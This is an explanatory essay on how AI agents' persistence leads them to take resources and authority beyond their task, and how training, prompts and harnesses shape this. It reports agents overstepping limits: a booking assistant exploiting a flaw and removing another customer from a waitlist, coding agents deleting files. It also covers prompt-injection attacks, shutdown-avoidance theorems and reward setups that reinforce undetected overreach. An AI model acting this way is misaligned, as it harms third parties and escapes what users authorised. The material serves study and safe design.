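# How task persistence leads AI agents to acquire resources and authority beyond the task, and how scope, cost and time limits contain it

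## What it means for an agent to persist and to exceed its task

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment service. Agents rarely achieve a large goal on the first attempt, so a useful agent must be persistent, meaning that it keeps pursuing the goal after failed attempts, either by repeating them or by changing its method. Persistence lets an agent finish long tasks without supervision. But some obstacles are deliberate, such as a spending limit or a locked account, and an agent that tries to get past every obstacle may end up using money, access or computing power that it was not given for the task.

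In August 2026, for example, news outlets reported on a man in Melbourne who had asked an AI assistant to book his gym classes. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, he wanted a place in a sold-out class, and the assistant used a flaw it found in the booking system to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. He then asked about moving up a waitlist on which he was fourth. The assistant removed another customer from the queue and told him that he was now third. Alarmed, he asked it to put the other person back, but it replied that it could not, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*.

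The story rests largely on the man's own word. He works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, which made many readers doubt him, and he has since deleted his blog post about it. The Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that advises the country on cyber security, issued a notice the day after the broadcaster ABC ran the story, but the notice relied on the ABC's report and added no new findings (ASD, 2026). The case is therefore poor evidence of how often agents behave like this, but it is useful for defining terms because most people know how a gym waitlist works and what a member may fairly do to get off it.

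### How an agent runs

The assistant was OpenClaw, an open-source program developed by Peter Steinberger, and it reportedly ran on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a web page or book anything by itself. The program around it, here OpenClaw, is called the harness. It runs the model's tool calls, feeds back the results and determines when a run continues or ends.

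A run starts when the user states a goal. The harness passes the goal to the model along with a description of the available tools. The model writes a tool call, for example a request to list Thursday's classes. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to write its next call. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a call, or until the harness ends the run. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarize this process as an agent that is given a task and a starting state, issues a sequence of tool calls and terminates. The whole sequence is the agent's trajectory. The term is useful because each step can look reasonable while the sequence produces a result the user never intended.

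A failure enters the loop as one more result. The model receives text such as "Class full" and chooses a next step based on the goal and everything that has failed so far. An accidental obstacle, such as a server timeout, may look much like a deliberate one, such as a rule on how far ahead members can book, because both can arrive as a short error message. Either the model infers which kind it has met, or something outside the model has to enforce the deliberate limits.

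The harness determines which tools and credentials the model can use, which calls need a person's approval, and what happens when the model stops. Some harnesses offer a goal loop, a setting that sends the agent back to work until a stated goal counts as reached. These choices have a large effect on how often agents exceed what the user authorised. Qu and colleagues gave harmless tasks to four coding agents, in about 7,500 runs, and counted the runs in which the agent did at least one thing the user had not authorised. OpenHands, whose harness asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which are more permissive, did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 1.1% in one harness and 27.7% in another. Changing the model within one harness also moved the rate, by as much as 15.9 percentage points.

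Steinberger told Information Age that the gym incident could have happened "with any harness, not just OpenClaw", and that the latest models from the leading laboratories would usually refuse to do this. Such an incident may well be possible with any harness, but according to figures from Qu and colleagues, the likelihood varies a great deal between harnesses, at least for coding work.

### Principal, resource, authority and scope

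The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and who can grant it permission. In the gym case, the principal was the man in Melbourne. The gym was a third party, but its rules limited the permissions he could grant. He could let the assistant log in to his account and make bookings in his name, but not cancel a stranger's reservation, because he had no right to do that himself.

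A resource is anything an agent can use up or use for a task, such as money, computing power, data, accounts or time. Places in a class and the membership fee on the man's card are both resources. Authority is permission or access that lets an agent act, such as a credential, an administrator right or an approval. The two often come together, since a login gives access to the resources behind it. However, an agent can have access that nobody gave it. A weakness in the gym's software let the agent reach other customers' reservations, though nobody had given it permission to act on them.

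A task's scope is the set of sub-goals, actions and side effects that the principal has authorised, expressly or by implication. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, described the idea fairly fully in its October version. In that version, a scope determines which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (time or money spent, data or access required), and when the assistant must pause for clarification or approval. In one example, about a business trip to London, the assistant asks for confirmation of its plan before it books anything. The plan has a total budget of $4,000, a named travel account to pay from and 24 hours to finish.

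Few people would write such a plan for a gym class. The man only implied most of the scope of his request, namely that the gym's booking rules would apply and that other members would keep their places. Scope also goes unstated in professional work. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested checkers, which are AI models that approve or block each action a coding agent proposes. Most of the out-of-scope actions counted as such because of rules the checkers were not given.

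OpenAI replaced its 2025 Model Spec in October 2026, and the new version relies more on the implied part of a scope. OpenAI's stated aim, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is for models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command, the order in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users take precedence, fundamentally unchanged. He also noted a new rule that a model should not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly.

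### Overreach and acquisition

Overreach is an action outside the scope, whether or not it helps to complete the task. Qu and colleagues formally define a version of this for coding agents, which they call an overeager action. An action is overeager if the user's prompt does not authorise it, "explicitly or implicitly", and it either changes something in the environment or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as the folder where a computer keeps its access keys. An agent that considers a forbidden deletion but drops the idea has therefore done nothing overeager. The definition applies whether or not the agent finishes its task.

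Qu and colleagues use the running example of a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is a backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. In one run, Claude Code deleted everything. It had completed the task as worded and had the technical skill to do the job properly, but it exceeded what the user had authorised. Qu and colleagues therefore treat overeager behaviour as a problem of authorisation, separate from failures of capability.

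The agent in the folder gained nothing by its overreach. Acquisition is overreach in which an agent gains the use of a resource or authority that it was not granted for the task. The gym assistant, seeking places in classes, obtained reservations that the booking rules withheld from every member, and along the way it used a power over other people's bookings. A resource the agent can already use for one task can still be acquired for another. Suppose the man had saved a payment card with his assistant for buying groceries, and the assistant had used it to buy him a premium gym membership with earlier booking rights. That would be acquisition, because he had provided the card only for groceries.

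The man's question about moving up the waitlist gave the agent some grounds for trying to move him up, since nobody moves up unless someone else moves down or leaves, but much weaker grounds for how it did so. He asked what was possible, and the agent answered by trying it on a real customer. ASD described the removal as something the user "didn't explicitly approve" and the agent could not reverse. It is also hard to read implied approval into the request, given how people ordinarily treat queues.

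### Responses to a failed attempt

Suppose an agent tries to book a class that is full. A persistent agent can check again every ten minutes in case someone cancels. It can also try another permitted method, such as booking a later class, joining the waitlist or messaging the front desk. The third possible response, and the only one that is acquisition, is to gain something that nobody granted it, such as a place that the rules hold back or control over someone else's reservation.

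The three look much the same inside the loop, because in each case the model responds to a failure by writing another tool call. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, describes agents that keep a legitimate goal while their workarounds exceed the authority granted for the original task. Checking only that the agent is still working on the booking would therefore miss the problem. The technique alone doesn't distinguish the cases either. Logging in through a second account is a permitted method if the man's wife has lent hers for the purpose, but it is acquisition if the agent found her password in a saved file.

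Repeating an action gives an agent no new access, but it can still do harm. Every attempt uses resources. OpenAI counted even generating text as a side effect, since it may use up the user's time and money. A booking site has to answer each request, so an agent that checks every second, or a thousand agents that check every minute, can slow the site down for everyone else.

In The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, said that after he gave the same assistant program access to his iMessage account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. It is unclear whether these were retries of a failed step. Boyd had granted the access himself, so the trouble lay in how the agent used it. Permission to send messages hardly implies permission to send hundreds of them, so at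 some point the agent overreached its scope, though without acquiring further resources or authority.

An agent can also stop and ask. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, an assistant that could not complete a task within its scope had to tell the user and seek approval, even if the out-of-scope action seemed to be in the user's best interest. If a class were full, the agent would report that the man was fourth in line and perhaps offer to look at Friday.

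### Acquisition for the task, for its own sake, and for an attacker

The gym assistant gained access to the reservations in order to make a booking. That access was an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. The man saw it that way too, writing, "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful," as quoted in OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot*. ASD connected the incident with specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut or loophole that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with the user's intention.

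An agent that pursued resources for their own sake would be different and more worrying. It would presumably keep gathering access after making the booking, or gather access that was no use for the booking. OpenAI's 2025 text barred models from accumulating computing power, data or credentials as an end in itself, and separately listed resource acquisition for any purpose among the high-risk activities that need explicit authorisation. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an agent is acquiring resources for a task or for their own sake. A spare credential picked up mid-task fits either description, and the better test is what the agent does when the resource no longer helps. Nothing in the reports of the gym case suggests that this agent had any goal beyond the booking.

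Misuse by an attacker is a separate problem. AI models are prone to prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in material that the model will read, and the model follows it. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* gives the example of hidden text on a web page that induces a visiting agent to reveal its user's personal data. Krebs on Security (2026) reported an attack on Cline, a coding assistant, that began with an instruction hidden in the title of a problem report and ended with a tampered version of Cline going out as an official update. The update passed the authority that developers had given Cline to a second agent they had not chosen.

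An outsider supplied the goal in that attack, and persistence may have played no part, since an agent can obey a planted instruction at the first attempt. The gym case involved no attacker. A legitimate user made an ordinary request, and the agent overreached in pursuing it. Qu and colleagues likewise limit their benchmark to harmless prompts that the agent could fulfil without leaving its scope.

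### What persistence is good for

An agent that gave up at the first error would seldom overreach in pursuit of a blocked task, but it would be of little use for work that takes hours or days, where most errors are accidents and the right response is to try something else. Axios discussed the gym assistant, and OpenAI's agents that broke out of a testing environment, alongside Claude's major advance on a 167-year-old problem in mathematics. Claude went through 650 failed ideas before making the advance, and the person overseeing it said that he had contributed little beyond encouragement such as "keep going". Trying a new idea for a proof takes more computing time but normally doesn't require anyone else's account or permission, so an agent could fail hundreds of times on that problem and stay within its scope.

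## Why trying again and gaining resources can pay for a goal-directed agent

After a failed attempt, an agent can try again, try something else or give up. Which of these serves its goal best depends on how valuable success is, how likely another attempt is to work, and the time and resources it would take. A small mathematical model can make this comparison exact, though only as an illustration, since language models do not work through such a calculation before each tool call. But the model shows which behaviour serves the goal best, and training that rewards completed tasks will tend to push agents towards that behaviour.

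### When to stop retrying

Suppose that completing the task adds V to the agent's payoff and each try subtracts c. At the start, the agent thinks the task is possible with probability q. If it is possible, each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. In the gym case, a try might be checking a full class again in case someone has cancelled.

A run of n failures can come about in two ways. Either the task is possible and every try failed anyway, which has probability q(1 − p)^n, or the task is impossible, which has probability 1 − q. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief that the task is possible after n failures is

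q(1 − p)^n / (q(1 − p)^n + 1 − q).

The next try succeeds with probability p times this belief, so its expected benefit is pV times this belief. The agent should stop when this benefit falls below c. It does not need to look further ahead, because each failure lowers the belief and makes later tries worth even less.

Here is how the numbers run when V = 100, q = 0.9 and p = 0.3:

| Failures so far | Belief that the task is possible | Expected benefit of the next try |
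|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 27.0 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 25.9 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 18.1 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 6.1 |
| 13 | 0.08 | 2.4 |
| 14 | 0.06 | 1.7 |

If a try costs 2, the agent stops after 14 failures. About one run in ten ends that way, and in 94% of those runs the task was impossible. At a hundredth of the cost, 0.02 per try, the agent stops after 27 failures. That is less than twice as many, because each failure cuts the odds that the task is possible by 30%. If tries cost nothing, the agent never stops, because its estimate of the chance of success never reaches zero and any chance is worth a free try.

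The cost c in the model can plausibly be zero, because it is the cost as the agent counts it. If the user pays for the computing and nothing in the agent's goal or instructions refers to the bill, c is zero however much each try costs the user.

The agent also persists longer if it starts out more confident that the task can be done. With q = 0.99 and a cost of 2, it goes on for 21 failures. With q = 1 it never stops, provided that pV exceeds c, because an agent certain that the task can be done attributes every failure to bad luck. The agent stops sooner if giving up has some value. The model has so far set that value at zero, but if an honest report that the class is full is worth 50 to the agent, success adds only 50 to what it could have by stopping, and it stops after 12 failures instead of 14.

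Assuming that tries are independent overstates the value of simple repetition. If a booking site rejects a request because of a fixed rule, it will reject an identical request too, and the agent will learn almost nothing from repeating it. To have a new chance of success, the agent has to change its method or its resources.

### What a new resource is worth

Now suppose the agent knows the task is possible. It then learns nothing from a failure and faces the same choice as before. Let W be the value of continuing. A try uses resources worth c, succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, so W = pV − c + (1 − p)W. Solving for W gives W = V − c/p. The agent needs 1/p tries on average, so c/p is the expected value of the resources it uses.

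With V = 100 and c = 2, an agent whose tries succeed 5% of the time needs twenty tries on average, which cost 40 and leave 60. If its tries succeed half the time, it needs two on average, which cost 4 and leave 96. The agent therefore comes out ahead if it spends less than 36 on something that raises p from 0.05 to 0.5, which could be a faster computer, a paid account or an administrator's password. The formula has no term for permission, so a password that someone gave the agent and one it found in a file are worth the same if they have the same effect on p.

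If each try costs only 0.02, the same improvement is worth 0.36, since the agent can succeed by continuing to try. A low cost per try therefore weakens the incentive to acquire resources or access, as long as some permitted method eventually works. It does not weaken that incentive when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction. If the gym's rules close a class to the agent, repeated requests will not get it a place, and continuing by permitted methods is worth nothing. If access to the booking system would give each try a 50% chance, that access is worth 96 at a cost of 2 per try, and almost 100 at a cost of 0.02.

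The agent often will not know which kind of obstacle it faces. Take the earlier case, with q = 0.9, p = 0.3 and c = 2, and suppose the agent could also gain access that would make the task certainly possible, with a 50% chance of success per try. At the outset, the permitted method is worth about 81, because the agent will probably succeed and expects to spend about 9 on tries. Access would add only about 15. After 14 failures, the permitted method is worth nothing, so access would add 96. Trying with access is worth 96 at either point, but each failure lowers the value of the permitted method, so the agent has more to gain from access.

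Costs that fall on others do not enter the agent's sum unless its goal gives them weight. When the gym assistant removed another customer from the waitlist, the cost to the agent was a tool call or two, and the customer lost a place. Suppose that an acquisition is worth 36 to the agent, costs it 1 and costs someone else 60. Everyone together is 25 worse off, yet the agent's own sum shows a gain of 35. (Penalties for side effects, one of the remedies that a later section covers, try to put the missing 60 back into the sum.)

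### From one task to many goals

None of this depended on what the task was, and a much older and more general argument starts from that point. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that AI systems with harmless goals could still be harmful, because advanced systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them.

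The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading, since people have no drive to fill out their tax returns, though doing so helps them with many of their other goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) restates the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's first example is survival, because an agent with a goal that lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it places no value on its own existence. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both theses hold, one can predict something about what a very capable agent will do without knowing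 its final goal.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) states the argument about resources mathematically. Its model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent allocates resources to the regions, and the resources in a region determine which actions the agent can take there. The agent chooses the plan that leads to the most valuable final state, whose value is the sum of the regions' values. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, perhaps the one where people live, and could carry out a "cheap lunch" there. This is the paper's term for a plan that may need some resources to start but uses none of them up, and that yields new ones along the way. Solar panels are the paper's example, since they eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. The paper proves that if the agent has the necessary resources to spare, it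 can add a cheap lunch to a plan that would have left the region alone, and lose nothing by it.

The proof guarantees only that the agent does no worse. It does strictly better if its best strategy includes an action it cannot take without the extra resources, as when it needs access it does not have. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent will take such resources unless its goal gives it a specific reason not to. They also find that it will trade and cooperate only while doing so gains it more than force would.

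Bostrom's wording doesn't distinguish between what is useful for an agent to have and what the agent is likely to pursue. Two philosophers have argued that the second doesn't follow from the first. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He then imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to hoard resources or develop advanced technology, since that would only delay the milk.

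Gallow's objection applies to everyday tasks. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model scores only the final state, so it doesn't penalize the time an agent spends gathering resources, whereas most users care how long they wait. In the retry model, the milk errand is a task with p close to 1. Raising p from 0.95 to 1 is worth about 0.1 when a try costs 2, and few acquisitions are worth making for so small a gain. But if the shop is shut, the agent can either wait until morning or get in some other way. If its goal is to get milk as soon as possible, the permitted method now causes the delay. The objection therefore removes the incentive to acquire resources only when the permitted method isn't blocked.

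Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents have more than one goal. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. In terms of the retry model, he counts harm to others when deciding whether an action is worthwhile. Whether AI agents do the same depends on how they are built, and he is fairly optimistic about language models. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

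That exchange shows that the model can recognise an outrageous plan when someone describes it in conversation. It is weaker evidence about how an agent with tools behaves while working on a task, where the overreach may be as small as one deletion. The coding agents that Qu and colleagues tested sometimes overreached even on harmless tasks.

### Why a modest goal does not remove the incentive

An agent with a limited goal can still have a use for unlimited resources. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example that Benson-Tilsen and Soares repeat. He imagined an AI that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, and uses up the Earth to build supercomputers that search for a proof. The AI needs only one proof, but however much computing power it has, more would make the search more efficient.

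In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Gallow quotes, Bostrom wrote that even an AI that only calculates digits of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources. The digits of pi never end, so the goal is unlimited even though it sounds modest. Bostrom also considered finite goals, such as making a million paperclips. An AI that reasons well about probabilities will never be completely certain that it has made them all, since it may have miscounted, so it has a reason to keep counting and checking after the work is done.

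The retry model gives the same result. Suppose a successful booking is worth 100, a confirmation message leaves the agent 99% sure that the booking went through, and each check has a 90% chance of finding and fixing any remaining fault. The first check is then worth 0.9, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. The agent makes no checks if each costs 2, and two if each costs 0.02. If checks cost nothing, it keeps checking forever and can benefit from anything that improves the checks.

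So Bostrom's argument depends on the losses from acting being zero or nearly zero, or on the agent being so powerful that it no longer notices them. A modest goal does limit what an agent will give up, because an agent with 100 at stake has no reason to lose more than 100 to succeed. But the limit applies only to losses the agent counts. If it counts its own tool calls and ignores harm to strangers, nothing in its calculation limits the harm it will do for a gym class.

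A goal that sounds modest can also be open-ended because of how it is worded. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists a superintelligence that only wants to keep a button pressed alongside one that maximises paperclips. Keeping the button pressed has no end date, so the agent has to guard against every future event that might release it, and each extra resource helps a little. "Make sure I always have a place" is much more like the button goal than "book me into Thursday's class", which is over by Thursday.

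### What the power-seeking theorems prove

A separate line of work studies agents whose goals are unknown, and its best-known result comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent takes actions to move between a finite number of states, each with some reward. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state. An optimal policy collects the most reward possible, usually with later rewards discounted.

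Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an agent could go on to collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state for good, which is worth 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay there will choose the better one, which is worth 2/3 on average. By this definition, a state that gives the agent more options has more power.

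The theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, and the proof swaps rewards between states. Suppose an agent can go left to one room, or right to a room with the same options and some extra ones. If a reward function makes going left best, swapping the rewards of the left room with those of the matching states on the right produces a function that makes going right best. Every reward function that makes left best therefore has a partner that makes right best, but some that make right best have no such partner. In this sense, keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues use a similar argument to show that, for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single state and there are usually many others where the agent could end up.

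These proofs cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained agents are rarely optimal. They also note that designers try to choose a good reward function, whereas the theorems count every swapped version equally. They only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their definition of power also doesn't guarantee that seeking it is optimal for most reward functions. In an example from their appendix, one path leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second path is best for two-thirds of reward functions.

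Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. The theorems concern agents that avoid shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs agents that seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and he finds little in the paper to connect the two. He also proposes a fix that seems too easy, which is to replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either the danger has an easy solution, or counting states is a poor way to predict what a sophisticated agent would do.

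Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If the values he places on those two acts were swapped, he would rob her, but this does not show that he could easily have become a robber.

This seems right, and it makes the theorems, whether alarming or reassuring, largely irrelevant to an agent with an assigned task. The user has stated the goal, so there is no need to ask what most goals would favour. Turner and colleagues themselves note that if only the shutdown state carries reward, shutdown is the state with the most power. Similarly, an agent rewarded for finishing and stopping has good reason to do both. What it will do to finish depends on the particular obstacle and on calculations like those above.

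Gallow asks which choices a superintelligent agent is more likely to make if its desires are drawn at random. For any two options in a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. With more options, or in a series of decisions, some biases appear. The agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that lead to further choices. Gallow finds no general bias towards gaining resources or staying alive. In one of his examples, the bias towards further choices favours playing Russian roulette, after which the agent faces the same choice again if it survives, over a safe option that ends the game.

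This counts against predicting catastrophe from an agent's intelligence alone, which is the prediction Gallow was criticising. But a booking assistant's goal isn't chosen at random. If the goal is to get a place in a class, access that opens the class helps, regardless of what randomly chosen desires would have favoured.

### When an agent would pay for more power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is true in the idea of convergence, and his results apply to bounded tasks better than the others do. He models a decision as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. At any point, the agent has a set of available lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about through its choices. The agent is more powerful when this set is larger. It maximises its expected utility, and Tarsney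 assumes almost nothing about its goals except that it does not value all outcomes equally.

One position can offer a larger set of lotteries than another in several senses. If it offers every lottery the other does and some more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose it, though the agent may be indifferent because the extra lotteries may be of no use to it. If it extends the set in every direction, so that the agent can make any outcome somewhat more likely than before, practically every agent will prefer it and will run at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can extend the set in this way. Free information never shrinks the set, because an agent can ignore what it learns.

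The result for sets that grow in every direction requires only that someone care about a single outcome, so it applies to a user who wants one place in one class as fully as to a paperclip maximiser. An important exception is an outcome that the agent can already bring about for certain. No resource can make that outcome more likely, so the set does not grow in that direction. An agent that is sure to complete a bounded task by permitted means therefore has no reason to acquire anything, except to save costs, but it has a reason again as soon as success is in doubt.

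Tarsney acknowledges that real options are seldom this simple, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal mainly needs protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds few outcomes good needs to make those more likely, so the two value different kinds of power. This difficulty comes from not knowing the goal. It matters much less for an agent with a stated task, because we can compare its options by how likely each is to complete the task.

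The prediction is stronger for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that tempting unless the attempt required great sacrifice or their prospects were already very good. In a world like the present one, where many parties hold some power and seeking more is risky, Tarsney thinks convergence may predict relatively little. An agent that wants one password to finish one job doesn't closely resemble either case. It has no prospect of near-absolute power, but the password may be easy to take and may carry little risk.

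He also allows that an agent might simply be averse to seeking power, in which case it might not seek it, however useful it would be. For a bounded task, whether the aversion restrains the agent depends on its size. Suppose the agent counts using access nobody granted as a loss of 40. That outweighs the 36 that the access would add when a permitted method is slow but works, but not the 96 it would add once the permitted methods have run out.

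## Where agents get their persistence: training rewards, prompts and goal loops

How long an agent keeps trying, and whether it has any aversion to using access nobody granted it, depends largely on choices people made before the run: how to reward the model in training, what to write in its prompt, and what the harness does when the model stops.

### Rewards for completed tasks

Developers train models for agent work partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores each run, and training makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. The simplest grader checks only the outcome, for example by running a program's tests, and gives 1 for success and 0 for anything else. An agent that accurately reports that a task is impossible then scores 0, the same as one that quits after a single try or wrecks the project. In the retry model, this means that stopping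 earns nothing and another try carries no penalty, so the agent loses nothing by continuing until it runs out of steps.

The policy-gradient formula, the basis of many of these training methods, shows how rewards change behaviour:

∇J = E[(R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

J is the average reward, and ∇ gives the change to the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model takes action aₜ at step t, given sₜ, everything it has seen so far. R is the reward for the whole run, b is a baseline, often the average reward over many runs, and E takes the average over runs. Training makes an action more likely if the runs that contain it tend to score above the baseline, and less likely if they tend to score below it. When the grader scores only the outcome, every action in a run gets the same weight, R − b. If an agent succeeds after using a password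 it found in a file, training reinforces the use of the password along with the rest of the work.

Suppose a model does 100 runs on a mix of tasks. It overreaches in 30 runs, of which 15 succeed, and stays in scope in 70, of which 5 succeed. The average reward is 0.2. The overreaching runs average 0.5, which is 0.3 above the baseline, and the in-scope runs average 0.07, about 0.13 below it. Training therefore makes overreach more common, even though the grader never looked for it. Other ways of grading the same 100 runs give different results:

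| What the grader does | Overreaching runs, relative to the average | In-scope runs, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards success only | +0.30 | −0.13 |
| Also subtracts 1 for every overreach | −0.40 | +0.17 |
| Subtracts 1, but catches only a third of overreaches | +0.07 | −0.03 |
| Rewards success and accurate reports of impossible tasks | −0.10 | +0.04 |

If the grader catches every overreach, any penalty above about 0.43 reverses the signs. If it catches only a third, the penalty has to exceed about 1.29. But even a large penalty does not discourage the overreach that the grader misses. Suppose the penalty is 2, the grader catches 10 of the 30 overreaching runs, and the caught and missed runs succeed equally often. As a group, the 30 runs fall below the average, but the 20 missed runs are 0.5 above it, further than they would be with no penalty. Training then encourages any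 kind of overreach that the grader reliably misses, while discouraging the kinds it detects.

One remedy is to grade the record of the run as well as its result. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) presents three training tasks in which the easy way to look finished breaks a requirement, and only the record can reveal the violation. One task checks whether the agent reports test results honestly. The other two are versions of the same job, in which the agent must replace a credential on a system that also holds other services' secrets.

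The last row of the table assumes that 40 of the in-scope runs ended with an accurate report that no permitted method existed, and that each report earned a reward of 1. Each report would have to earn more than 0.75 to make overreach less common. Grading would also require knowing which tasks are impossible, or the model could collect the reward by calling hard tasks impossible.

Graders can also penalize reports by accident. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes tests on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. Many agents did a task correctly but then submitted a report on it. The benchmark automatically marked these attempts as failures because the tasks called for no answer. The agents failed 14.9% of the tasks this way. A model trained on such scores would learn to leave out the report.

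### What changing the training does

Much of the case that training makes agents overreach is inferred from how finished agents behave. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks obstructed by errors, such as missing files, and found that many took unsafe steps to get past them. They concluded that today's agents appear to be optimised for completing tasks, with too few constraints on how they recover from errors. This is plausible, but they trained no models and left teaching agents to stop gracefully for future work.

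Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, varied the training, though with questions instead of agent tasks. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems and rewarded only correct answers. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know, but every problem had an answer, so that reply never earned a reward. Training cut the rate at which models declined to answer unanswerable questions, in some cases by 80% or more. After training, three of the four models declined fewer than one in ten of these questions on every test set.

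They then replaced 10% of the problems with versions that had no answer, for instance because a key number was missing, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. With this change, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of unanswerable word problems, up from 8% after the standard training. It also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, although all its training problems were mathematical. Its accuracy on five sets of answerable problems fell by zero to seven percentage points. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned little from the change.

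This is good evidence that rewards can determine whether a model admits that it cannot do something. It is weaker evidence about overreach, because these models had no tools and failed by making up answers. A direct test would be to train agents on blocked tasks, with and without credit for accurate reports, and compare how often they overreach.

### Prompts that tell the model to keep going

Early agents often stopped too soon, so developers used prompts to make them continue. OpenAI's 2025 *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* advised developers to tell the model to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". It also recommended reminders to use tools instead of guessing and to plan before each tool call. Together, the three instructions raised GPT-4.1's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects, by close to 20% in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI reported a 4%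 gain from planning but no separate figure for persistence.

OpenAI's full prompt for that benchmark also told the model that it already had everything it needed and that the problem was definitely solvable without the internet. An agent that treats this as true may never stop, as in the retry model. The claim is reasonable on a benchmark of solvable bugs, but a developer who copied it into a product would be telling the agent that its tasks were solvable when nobody had checked.

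The persistence prompt in OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, also from 2025, went further. It instructed the model never to stop or hand back to the user when uncertain, and not to ask the user to confirm its assumptions, because the model could always adjust later. Later adjustment was not possible when the gym assistant removed another customer from the waitlist. OpenAI offered the prompt to developers who wanted more autonomy, but reported no measured gain from it. For developers who wanted less, OpenAI suggested a limit of two tool calls, and advised that agents check with the user more readily before making a payment than before running a search.

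By then, urging a model to do more could already be counterproductive. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had been prompting models to be thorough when gathering information. This worked well with older models, but on small tasks GPT-5 often searched repeatedly for things it already knew, so Cursor softened the wording. OpenAI's 2026 *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advised developers not to carry over every old instruction, since many were written for models that needed more help to stay on track.

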